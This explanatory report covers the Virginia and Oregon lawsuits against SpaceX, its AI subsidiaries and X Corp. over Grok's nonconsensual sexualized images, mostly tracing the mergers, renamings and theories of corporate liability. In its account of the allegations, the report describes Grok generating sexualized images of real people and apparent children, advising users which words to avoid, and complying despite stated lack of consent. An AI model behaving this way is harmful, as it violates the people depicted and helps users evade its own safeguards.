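# Why SpaceX, SpaceX Super Intelligence and X Corp. are defendants in the Virginia and Oregon Grok lawsuits

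## The two lawsuits and the companies they name

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions and makes pictures and short videos. People use it on the social network X, formerly Twitter, and through its own app and website. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over sexualized images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok without those people's consent. The defendants include the company that builds Grok, the company that runs X, and SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that has owned both since February 2026.

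According to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the suits are separate but coordinated, and both states have hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed in Richmond City Circuit Court under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA). The court had not yet set a hearing when *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* (Willis, 2026) was published. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court, in Portland, under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA) and has asked for a jury.

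Both statutes govern how businesses treat consumers, and both allow the state to sue, so Virginia and Oregon are the plaintiffs. More than a dozen of the people in the images have brought their own cases. Each court will apply its own state's law, so the two could reach different results on much the same facts. The states want civil penalties, court orders against further violations, and the profits the companies allegedly made.

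Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue over Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report. The City of Baltimore (2026) had already sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance. Before Virginia sued, SpaceX had told investors in October that the state was weighing legal action.

### The defendants

Oregon sued four companies, and *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists their legal names.

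| Legal name | Former name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | None | Runs the rocket and satellite business; parent company of the group |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Apparently X.AI Corp. | Part of the AI business that builds Grok |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Apparently X.AI LLC | Part of the same AI business |
| X Corp. | None (the network it runs was called Twitter) | Owns and operates X |

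In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former employee, Grok's developer, xAI, described itself as two Nevada companies, X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC. Baltimore named the same pair in March 2026. The business became SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported, and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October. The two SpaceXSI companies in the Oregon suit also end in Corp. and LLC, so they are very probably the same pair under a new name. Public accounts of the two suits don't make clear how the companies divide the work of building and selling Grok.

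SpaceX no longer presents itself mainly as a rocket company. When it filed to go public in May 2026, it estimated the total market for its businesses at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

Virginia's list is less certain, because press accounts of its complaint do not give the full set of legal names. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) lists SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence. Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, list the same three but use the older name xAI. The full list may be longer, since So (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images*, says those three are "among" the defendants, and the Associated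 Press story in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) says both states sued "several Musk companies and subsidiaries". Virginia may well have named the same four companies as Oregon, but the press reports do not confirm this.

Musk is not one of Oregon's four defendants, and no press account lists him as a defendant in Virginia, but Virginia does allege that he led the decision to compete on sexual content.

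### The accusation

Virginia says the problem began in December 2025, when Grok's image generation and editing tools opened to all users. Anyone could reply to another person's photograph on X, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version. One woman, a plaintiff in a separate federal case, says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had made an image of her from it and posted it publicly. The states say the companies released these tools without protections that Oregon calls standard in the industry: adequate attempts to break the system before release, filters on both requests and finished images, outside evaluation, and effective monitoring of how people get around restrictions. Virginia also cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model's behavior. It included an instruction to "assume good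 intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor. Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, had a "Spicy" mode that turned pictures into sexualized clips, which the states treat as evidence of a plan to win users from competitors. When criticism grew in January, Grok's image tools became available only to paying subscribers. Virginia says this did not stop the images and only let the company earn money from them.

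Both suits are consumer protection cases, so they depend heavily on what the companies told the public, as well as on weak safeguards. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI had policies against it. On 14 January X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. The states call such assurances false. According to Reuters' account of Virginia's complaint, investigators in Jones's office found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and would advise users which words to avoid. In Reuters' own tests in February, after the new restrictions, Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when the user warned that the subject had not consented. Oregon also alleges that the companies failed to disclose risks they knew about, and it calls some of their practices "unconscionable", a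 legal term for conduct too unfair to be lawful.

In a statement on the day of the filings, SpaceXSI blamed users who had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked to defeat the safeguards, and said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It also said automated classifiers screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards. This account conflicts with the states' allegations about how well the safeguards worked and when, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute.

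### How many images

Both states rely on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies abuse on social media. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had generated, and estimated from it that about 3 million sexualized images were created with Grok and posted on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. About 23,000 of these were estimated to be images that appeared to depict children.

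The period is eleven days, counting the first and last days, as Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) reports. The Record gives eight days. The rates Oregon quotes, 190 sexualized images a minute and one image of an apparent child every 41 seconds, are correct only if the period is eleven days.

Each image in the sample stands for about 230 in the whole, so the estimates imply that some 13,000 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized and only about 100 appeared to show children. Sampling error could move the estimate of 3 million sexualized images by about one percent. It could move the estimate of 23,000 images appearing to show children by about a fifth in either direction, because that estimate rests on far fewer cases. The sample is therefore consistent with roughly 18,000 to 28,000 such images, and even 18,000 is a very large number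 for eleven days.

Classifying the images introduces more doubt than chance does, because a person or program had to judge what counted as sexualized and who looked like a child. The 3 million figure is also not a count of violations under either statute, since a sexualized image may be lawful or made with consent. The estimate covers only images posted on X, so it leaves out any others that people made in Grok's app or on its website.

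Both states also say that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children that the Center identified were still accessible in posts on X a week or more later. If the Center identified about 100 such images, around 30 remained. A sample that small only weakly supports a precise percentage, but it shows that X had not removed all of the images.

Oregon also cites figures from the CyberTipline, the national channel through which online companies report suspected child exploitation. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon presents the increase as evidence about Grok's safeguards, but it is weaker evidence than the Center's sample. The reports concern suspected exploitation in general and do not count images that Grok made, and a company that searches more thoroughly will report more. Oregon's complaint about the quality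 of the reports is harder to dismiss, because fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 that xAI submitted from 2025 onward were actionable at first. The rest lacked information that investigators needed.

Oregon cites SpaceX's filings to show how far an image could spread. The filings report about 550 million combined monthly users for X and Grok, about 117 million of whom had used Grok's AI features.

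### Separate companies and two kinds of liability

Under American law, each company is a separate legal person. It owns its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, even when another company owns all of it. Corporations and limited liability companies, the "Corp." and "LLC" in Oregon's list, are different legal forms, but this is true of both. A state that wants a judgment against three companies must therefore give the court a reason for each one.

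Suppose a parent company owns a bakery and a shop. The bakery makes bread with spoiled flour, and the shop sells it under a sign that promises fresh ingredients. A customer who falls ill can sue the bakery over the bread and the shop over the sign. Both claims rest on direct liability, a company's responsibility for its own actions. The parent has so far only owned the other two, and ownership alone does not make it responsible.

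The customer could still hold the parent liable. If the parent's managers, acting for the parent, ordered the bakery to use the spoiled flour, the parent itself did wrong and is also directly liable. If they did not, the customer must argue for derivative liability, which makes one company responsible for what another did. The usual argument is veil piercing, in which the customer asks the court to stop treating owner and company as separate because the owner abused the separation, for instance by emptying the bakery's bank account, leaving nothing for people with claims against it. Courts are reluctant to pierce the veil. Direct liability is usually easier to prove, provided there is evidence of what the parent's own people did.

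Grok's developer is roughly like the bakery and X Corp. like the shop, but X Corp. also hosted the images, and xAI made promises of its own. SpaceX is the parent, and the states' announcements describe its role in more than one way. The headline of the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* calls it the parent company of X, xAI and Grok, but ownership alone would not be enough to make it liable. The text below the headline describes SpaceX as operating X and developing Grok. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Rayfield says that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product" without the necessary safeguards. Taken literally, these last two descriptions are claims of direct liability.

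The wording of a press release should be given less weight than that of a pleading. Baltimore's lawyers were more careful in their complaint, which describes x.AI as the developer of Grok and X Corp. as the owner and operator of X, and names SpaceX itself as a defendant. The distinction matters because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, some weeks after the eleven days that the Center studied. For images from those days, the states must either show that SpaceX was involved in Grok before it owned xAI, or find a legal basis for passing xAI's responsibility to SpaceX.

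## How xAI, X and SpaceX became one corporate group

Elon Musk controlled SpaceX, X and xAI before any of them owned another. He founded SpaceX in 2002, bought Twitter in October 2022 and founded xAI in 2023. xAI launched Grok that November. In March 2025 xAI bought X, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, including X, which brought all three businesses under one parent. The AI business has since changed its name twice, first to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI. In his announcements, Musk has tended not to distinguish changes of name from changes of owner, which have very different consequences for a lawsuit.

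### xAI buys X

xAI and X Corp. began as separate companies, although X gave Grok its first users. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the company that owned X Corp. The date comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus that SpaceX filed on 1 June before it sold shares to the public. xAI paid in its own stock, and the deal valued X at $33 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO*. xAI also inherited $12 billion of debt from X, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*.

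The deal probably created a holding company that owned the AI business and the social network as separate subsidiaries. TaxProf Blog inferred this from Nevada company filings and press reports. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (4 February 2026) likewise describes "XAI Holdings" as the owner of both. Its full legal name was X.AI Holdings Corp., which is easy to confuse with X.AI Corp., one of the two companies that described themselves as Grok's developer in 2025. Press reports use "xAI" variously for the holding company, the developer and the whole business, while the 2026 merger papers use it only for the holding company.

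During the eleven days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied, Grok's developer and X Corp. were affiliates with the same owner, which was not SpaceX.

SpaceX did have a financial interest in xAI by then. In July 2025 it committed to invest $2 billion, probably for less than 5% of the company, by TaxProf Blog's estimate. Tesla, Musk's car company, also invested or promised $2 billion in January 2026, and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, invested $3 billion. Stakes of this size give their holders a share of the profits but no power to run the company. Musk was already in charge of both SpaceX and xAI, but he controlled each one separately.

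xAI needed the money. It was spending as much as $1 billion a month, and Bloomberg Law described a business with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies.

### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX and X.AI Holdings Corp. signed a merger agreement on Saturday 31 January 2026, with closing set for Monday 2 February. Musk announced the purchase that Monday in a signed statement on SpaceX's website. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Reuters, citing figures from the data company LSEG, called it the largest merger or acquisition in history.

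The terms became public months later, when SpaceX attached the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) to its stock market filing. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Current and former xAI staff could take $75.46 in cash per share instead, but Musk and his trust could not. The agreement valued a SpaceX share at $526.59 for tax withholding, which made 0.1433 of a share worth the same $75.46.

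These terms support the valuation reported in the press. X.AI Holdings Corp. had about 3.19 billion shares outstanding, worth about $241 billion at $75.46 each. The total rises to roughly $252 billion with staff options and awards, and shares that investors had agreed to buy but not yet paid for, before subtracting what option holders would have to pay to exercise their options.

Musk signed the agreement for X.AI Holdings Corp. as its president. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, signed for SpaceX and for two companies SpaceX had set up for the deal. The agreement required approval from shareholders holding a majority of the votes at each company. Neither side could end it before closing without the other's consent.

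The agreement contains no assurance from xAI about lawsuits or compliance with the law, although companies selling themselves often give one. X.AI Holdings Corp. gave assurances on only three subjects: that it and its subsidiaries validly existed, that its share count was accurate, and that it had authority to make the deal. These lapsed at closing. Reuters reported that week that X was already under investigation in Europe over Grok's sexualized images. If SpaceX has to pay for what Grok produced in January, it has no warranty in the agreement under which to recover the money from xAI's former shareholders.

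### How the merger worked

In the simplest kind of merger, two companies become one, which takes on the liabilities of both. A buyer that wants to avoid taking on the target's liabilities can use a triangular merger, in which a new subsidiary of the buyer merges with the target. In a *reverse* triangular merger, the new subsidiary disappears and the target survives as a subsidiary of the buyer.

SpaceX's purchase began this way, but the agreement then added a second merger:

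1. SpaceX formed two companies in Nevada, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, and owned all of both.
2. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. and ceased to exist. X.AI Holdings Corp. kept its property, contracts and debts.
3. This merger also changed who held the shares. Shareholders of X.AI Holdings Corp. gave up their shares for SpaceX stock or, in the case of staff who chose it, cash. SpaceX's shares in K2 Merger Sub Inc. turned into shares in X.AI Holdings Corp., which made SpaceX its only owner.
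4. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC and ceased to exist. The LLC survived and took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

The first three steps are the reverse triangular merger, which X.AI Holdings Corp. survived. In the second merger, an LLC that SpaceX owned replaced it. Early reports that xAI survived as a subsidiary were therefore right about the business but not quite right about its holding company.

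The companies that built Grok and ran X were not parties to either merger. Their contracts, debts and any claims against them stayed with them. One woman found on 3 January that Grok had made a sexualized image of her. If she had a claim against Grok's developer that day, she still had it against the same company on 3 February, even though its ultimate owner had changed.

The agreement leaves the effects of the mergers to Nevada law. Under chapter 92A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the surviving company takes on the liabilities of the one that disappears, and lawsuits already under way can continue. X.AI Holdings LLC is therefore responsible for the liabilities of X.AI Holdings Corp.

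Neither merger by itself transferred these obligations to SpaceX. Under the agreement, SpaceX directly takes over some obligations to xAI's staff, covering stock plans, options and unvested share awards. The agreement has no similar clause for xAI's other debts or for legal claims. Whether a court would respect the separation between the companies depends on what SpaceX itself did and on each state's law.

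SpaceX has also accepted some of its subsidiaries' debts by contract. According to Business Reporter, subsidiaries tied to xAI signed three leases for AI infrastructure worth about $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or its affiliates guaranteed all of them. The leases involve Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. A guarantee covers only the debt it names, so these don't cover Virginia's or Oregon's claims. But they show that SpaceX and the AI business are less financially separate than the merger agreement alone suggests.

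### The reasons for this structure

On 5 February, three days after the announcement, Reuters reported on the reasons for the transaction, citing people familiar with it who asked not to be named because the details were not yet public. They described advantages in debt, tax and legal liability.

Lenders can often demand repayment of bonds and loans if the borrower's ownership changes. xAI owed the $12 billion from X and at least $5 billion more that it had borrowed since, though Reuters could not establish the total. According to the sources, the two-step merger meant that xAI did not have to repay bondholders at the time of the deal. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, pointed out that xAI's debt terms made an exception for Musk, its principal investor, and his affiliates, and SpaceX presumably counted as one. An ordinary merger might therefore have avoided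 repayment too, in which case the two-step structure only made that certain. Bondholders were pleased with the deal, and bonds that traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of it had reached 113.5 cents two days after the announcement.

The second merger was meant to let xAI's shareholders defer tax on their new SpaceX shares until they sold them. A reverse triangular merger on its own qualifies for this deferral only if shareholders exchange control of the target, broadly 80% of its stock, for the buyer's voting stock, and the target keeps substantially all of its property. Paying staff in cash makes both conditions harder to meet. The merger agreement cites a 2001 Internal Revenue Service ruling that treats two linked mergers as a single direct one, for which the limits on cash are much looser. TaxProf Blog correctly suggested, before the agreement was public, that SpaceX had relied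 on this ruling.

Federal income tax law normally treats an LLC with a single corporate owner as part of that owner, so X.AI Holdings LLC's assets now count as SpaceX's for tax purposes. Under company law, the LLC is still a separate company with its own debts. Because the two bodies of law have different purposes, the tax treatment is poor evidence of who must pay a judgment.

When an acquired company becomes a subsidiary, none of its earlier liabilities "necessarily become liabilities of the parent", said Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed. A court could still hold the parent liable on other grounds, including its own conduct. Reuters therefore went too far when it wrote that the structure protects SpaceX "from any legal liability" arising from xAI.

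The published agreement confirms the two mergers, the Nevada companies and the tax plan, but does not give avoiding debt repayments or lawsuits as a reason for the structure. The evidence that SpaceX had those aims still comes from Reuters' unnamed sources, though both are common reasons for buying a company this way.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI

A brand is the name a business uses with the public, and the business can change it quickly. A company's legal name is the one on file with the state that created it. Changing the legal name requires a formal filing, but the company remains the same legal person, with the same debts. A company that dissolves stops trading, settles what it owes and eventually ceases to exist.

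On 6 May 2026 Musk said that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reported this as a merger of xAI into SpaceX. If the companies that built Grok had literally merged into SpaceX itself, it would have been very important for the lawsuits, because SpaceX would have inherited their liabilities and lost the protection that the February structure was meant to provide.

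SpaceX's filings from the following weeks don't support a literal reading of Musk's statement. Two weeks later, its first public prospectus still described xAI as a subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The prospectus deserves more weight on this point than Musk's remark, because securities law makes a company liable for material errors in a prospectus. But the filing also listed "organizational restructurings" among the steps SpaceX was still taking to build up its AI business, according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX could have moved staff, contracts or whole companies within the group after May.

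xAI officially rebranded as SpaceXAI on 6 July, when its account on X announced the new name (Moon, 2026, *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI*). A month later, when SpaceX issued its first quarterly report as a public company, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) still referred to patent disputes involving SpaceX's "xAI subsidiary".

The SpaceXAI name lasted about three months. On 4 October Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump had called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence". This second change seems to have affected legal names as well as the brand. When Oregon sued seven weeks later, two of its defendants had "SpaceX Super Intelligence" in their legal names. Virginia also sued one of them, SpaceX Super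 Intelligence Corp., according to Claims Journal.

### What happened to X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC

X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC most likely changed their legal names but remained the same companies, as the matching "Corp." and "LLC" suggest. According to Silverman, Oregon also sued the two SpaceXSI companies alongside their parent. Oregon would have had little reason to sue them separately if the AI business had merged into SpaceX.

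However, this evidence is indirect. xAI said in 2025 that both companies were formed in Nevada, so a record of the name changes at the Nevada Secretary of State's office would be direct proof. The matching endings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because X.AI Holdings LLC is an LLC too. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC could be that holding company renamed, though it would probably have kept "Holdings" in its name.

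For claims over images from January, most of the alternatives lead to a similar place:

- If the companies only changed their names, the claims are against the same companies as before.
- If they merged into other subsidiaries, the surviving subsidiaries inherited the claims.
- If SpaceX dissolved them, Nevada law still allows suits over earlier conduct for a limited time.
- If they transferred the Grok business to newly formed companies, the states would have to show that the new companies are responsible for what the old ones did. Courts often allow this when a business carries on under the same owners, but it is an extra thing to prove.

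A merger of the developer into SpaceX itself would change the case most, because SpaceX would then be directly liable for the developer's debts. This possibility also has the least evidence. Musk's May statement supports it, but the prospectus and Oregon's list of defendants suggest otherwise.

### The group today

The parent company, a Texas corporation, is still called Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and has not taken the AI business's name, as the cover of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending 30 September shows. Its shares began trading on 12 June, and it raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Public shareholders will therefore bear part of the cost if SpaceX loses the lawsuits. Musk kept control through shares with extra votes.

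The merger agreement put X.AI Holdings LLC under SpaceX, and the AI companies and X Corp. under X.AI Holdings. The continuing reorganization may have changed the layers between SpaceX and those companies, but there is no sign that SpaceX has sold the AI business or X.

In SpaceX's June prospectus, "SpaceX", "we" and "our" mean the parent and all its consolidated subsidiaries, unless the context requires otherwise. A sentence there saying that "we" developed Grok would therefore not show that the parent's own employees did. SpaceX has also set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, according to Swift, but this is a total for the group, so it does not show which company would pay.

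SpaceX's accounts, read alone, could also easily mislead someone about when it bought xAI and X. Because Musk controlled all three businesses, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts to include xAI and X for the periods before it bought them. Its 2025 accounts therefore include Grok's results, although SpaceX did not own Grok's developer at any time that year.

The table shows the actual owners at each date. Only the deals of March 2025 and February 2026 changed the parent of either business.

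| Date | Event | Owner of Grok's developer | Owner of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | xAI launches Grok | Musk and other xAI investors | Musk and other investors, through X Holdings Corp. |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys X | X.AI Holdings Corp., owned by Musk and other investors | X.AI Holdings Corp. |
| 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Period covered by the Center's estimate | X.AI Holdings Corp.; SpaceX probably holds under 5% of it | X.AI Holdings Corp. |
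| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | SpaceX, through X.AI Holdings LLC | SpaceX, through X.AI Holdings LLC |
| 6 May 2026 | Musk says xAI will be dissolved as a separate company | SpaceX, through subsidiaries | SpaceX, through subsidiaries |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX shares begin public trading | SpaceX, now with public shareholders | SpaceX, now with public shareholders |
| 6 July 2026 | AI business takes the SpaceXAI brand | SpaceX | SpaceX |
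| 4 October 2026 | Musk announces the change to SpaceXSI | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon announce their suits | SpaceX | SpaceX |

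## The states' case for naming all the companies

More than one company can violate either state's statute over the same product, though owning another company isn't enough by itself to make a company liable. The states allege that SpaceXSI built and sold Grok without adequate protections while claiming to have them, and that X Corp. brought Grok to X's users and assured those users they were safe. The case against SpaceX is harder to determine because most of the reported allegations are against the defendants as a group.

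### Which companies the statutes cover

The VCPA bans a list of deceptive practices "committed by a supplier in connection with a consumer transaction". A supplier can be a seller or licensor that advertises to consumers or deals with them, or a manufacturer or distributor that advertises a product and supplies it for others to resell. The definition can therefore cover both the company that makes a product and the company that offers it to the public.

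A consumer transaction includes advertising or licensing a service for personal use, as well as selling one. This matters because many people use X and Grok without paying. Virginia has already brought a VCPA case over a largely free app, TikTok. *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*, an announcement from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, reports that the Richmond City Circuit Court, where the Grok case is now, let every count proceed against TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true. The announcement mentions no ruling on when a parent company is liable, so the decision helps Virginia more on whether the VCPA covers free apps than on whether SpaceX is liable.

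Oregon's UTPA is broader. It applies to any "person", including corporations and other legal entities, who commits one of its listed practices in the course of business. Oregon therefore does not have to show that a defendant fits a definition like Virginia's "supplier", but it still has to show that each defendant committed a listed practice.

### What the states must prove

When Virginia sued Meta, it relied on three practices listed in the VCPA, according to HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*: claiming that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks, claiming that it meets a standard it doesn't meet, and using any other deception or false promise in a consumer transaction. A federal court has since refused to rule for Meta before trial, the Virginia Attorney General's Office reported. Virginia's main accusation over Grok would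 fit the same provisions. The state says the companies misrepresented that they "implemented and enforced safeguards" against harmful sexualized images, according to Rankin's (2026) Associated Press report, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

A claim about safeguards is a good basis for a deception case because a court can check whether the company had a working filter on a given date. Such a claim is much easier to prove false than a boast about a chatbot's personality.

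The UTPA also bans representing that a product has qualities it lacks, which can include failing to disclose a fact. Oregon's courts have read these provisions broadly. In 2015, the state's Court of Appeals let Oregon pursue Johnson & Johnson and its McNeil subsidiaries for selling the painkiller Motrin without disclosing a known risk that it was defective. In 2023, the Oregon Supreme Court held in a case about the drink 5-hour Energy that the state need not prove that a false claim about a product mattered to buyers. Both rulings should help Oregon argue that the companies hid known risks and made false assurances about Grok.

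Oregon also alleges that the companies used "unconscionable tactics", which the UTPA bans separately. The statute's examples include knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance and knowingly letting a customer enter a transaction that brings no material benefit. A court can add to these examples. Press accounts don't identify which of the companies' practices Oregon considers unconscionable. The example about ignorance seems the closest fit, since people who posted ordinary photographs on X may not have known that a stranger could use Grok to undress them. But the examples mostly concern unfair dealing with a particular customer, and a court might hesitate to extend them to the design of a chatbot.

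Under both statutes, a company that makes a false promise about a product can be liable even if another company built the product. In the earlier example, the shop is responsible for its sign even though the bakery chose the flour. A company can also be liable for selling the product while hiding a danger it knows about. Profit alone does not violate either law, but it helps show that a company was doing business with consumers.

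The VCPA gives Virginia a further reason to sue both the maker and the seller. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that the deceptive act was the manufacturer's and that the supplier had no control over it. If Virginia had sued only X Corp., X Corp. could have blamed a company that was not in the case.

### SpaceXSI

The case against SpaceXSI is the most straightforward. SpaceXSI built Grok, and most of the design failures the states describe were in the product itself. Virginia says that most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to make sexualized images. Industry practice is not a legal requirement, but if rivals had these protections, it is harder for the company to argue that they were impossible or that nobody had thought of them. Virginia also says that Musk's companies did not respond promptly when users openly shared ways around Grok's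 limits.

Advocacy groups had warned about the product before the images spread. The Consumer Federation of America led a coalition that included Common Sense Media and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In August 2025, months before the image tools opened to everyone, the federation's *Urgent Request for Investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* called on state and federal regulators to act over the "spicy" feature. It was addressed to regulators, so it does not prove what xAI's managers knew, but it was public and named the company.

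Because a weak safeguard is not in itself deceptive, the states also have to show that xAI misled consumers about its safeguards. They point to xAI's policies against sexual exploitation of children. Baltimore's earlier suit made a similar argument about Grok in general, alleging that xAI promoted it as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The marketing evidence complicates this argument. Virginia notes that from the start xAI promoted Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The company could reply that nobody who read this expected a cautious product. The states' best answer is that an adult can expect sexual jokes, or even nudity, from a chatbot and still believe a promise that it will not undress real people or children. The alleged deception would then be in the policies and assurances, and the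 "spicy" marketing would mainly be evidence of motive.

The January decision to limit image tools to paying subscribers also helps the states, because it removes much of the doubt about whether a consumer transaction took place.

Some earlier complaints were directed only at Grok's developer. A woman suing as Jane Doe named just X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which she filed in federal court in California on 23 January. A group of attorneys general wrote to xAI that month. According to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, they wanted the company to stop Grok from producing the images, eliminate the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. The last demand concerned X as well as Grok, which suggests why naming only the developer might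 not be enough.

### X Corp.

X Corp. gave Grok an audience and a supply of photographs. The attorneys general say X then spread the altered images to millions of people, according to The Record. These allegations concern X Corp.'s own service and would matter even if the company had not helped design the model.

X's users are also central to Virginia's account of who was deceived. Jones says the case is for the millions of Virginians with X accounts who were misled about the safety of their data and images, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. Many of the people in the images may never have used Grok, so it would be hard to call them its customers. But any who had X accounts were customers of X Corp., which had told them it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Virginia would lose much of this argument if X Corp. were not a defendant.

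The most specific of X's alleged deceptions is its 14 January announcement of new limits on editing pictures of real people. Virginia calls X's statements that month "false, deceptive or misleading" and says people could still make such images in Grok's own app and on its website. X Corp. could argue that the announcement was about the Grok account on X and was accurate. Virginia could argue that ordinary readers would have taken it to mean Grok had stopped producing these images. A court would have to consider the post's full wording and how consumers were likely to understand it. The wording would matter much less if tests show that the limits also failed on X itself.

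The same announcement said that X removed high-priority content, including child sexual abuse material. Removing posts was X Corp.'s job, and the states have evidence that some images of apparent children stayed up for a week or more. Even a few such images that X knew about and left up would raise questions about the promise.

X Corp. may also have earned money from the paid image tools. It sells subscriptions on X that include access to Grok, so some free users had a reason to subscribe when they lost the image tools. Company records should show how many subscribed and how the two businesses shared the money.

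### SpaceX

The table lists the main acts that the complaints or the attorneys general describe and the company they name for each. The attorneys general's statements are less useful than the complaints because they are not formal allegations.

| Alleged act | Company named | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" | xAI | Virginia's complaint, in Rankin |
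| Made misleading statements in January about image editing | X | Virginia's complaint, in Rankin |
| Declined to add standard safeguards and published a permissive system prompt | "Defendants" | Virginia's complaint, in Rankin |
| Promoted Grok as having a "rebellious streak" | SpaceX and its subsidiaries | Virginia's complaint, in The Record |
| Told consumers they were protected from abuse | xAI and X | Jones, in Stanciuc |
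| Lied about safety measures | xAI | Rayfield, in Silverman |
| Knowingly designed a product without necessary safeguards | SpaceX | Rayfield, in the Oregon Department of Justice release |
| Developed Grok and operates X | SpaceX | Virginia Attorney General's Office |

These reports of the complaints link SpaceX by name to only one specific act, promoting Grok's "rebellious streak", and they name its subsidiaries alongside it. That is a weak basis for a claim against SpaceX, because xAI used the phrase when it launched Grok in November 2023, more than two years before SpaceX bought the company. Virginia would need to show that SpaceX also used the phrase and that it misled consumers about Grok's safety. The Record also says the suits blame executives "at a subsidiary" for the decision to allow sexual deepfakes, though it reports separately that Virginia accuses Musk of leading that decision.

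The attorneys general also mostly attribute the deception to the subsidiaries. Jones named xAI and X. Rayfield named xAI, but he may have meant X Corp. too, because his department's announcement uses "xAI" for both the AI and the social media subsidiaries. When Rayfield named SpaceX, he accused it of designing an unsafe product rather than of deception.

The two complaints may well contain more about SpaceX than the press has reported. States commonly sue a corporate group collectively as "Defendants" because they often cannot tell which company employed whom until they get internal documents. Baltimore also uses the term in its complaint against the same group.

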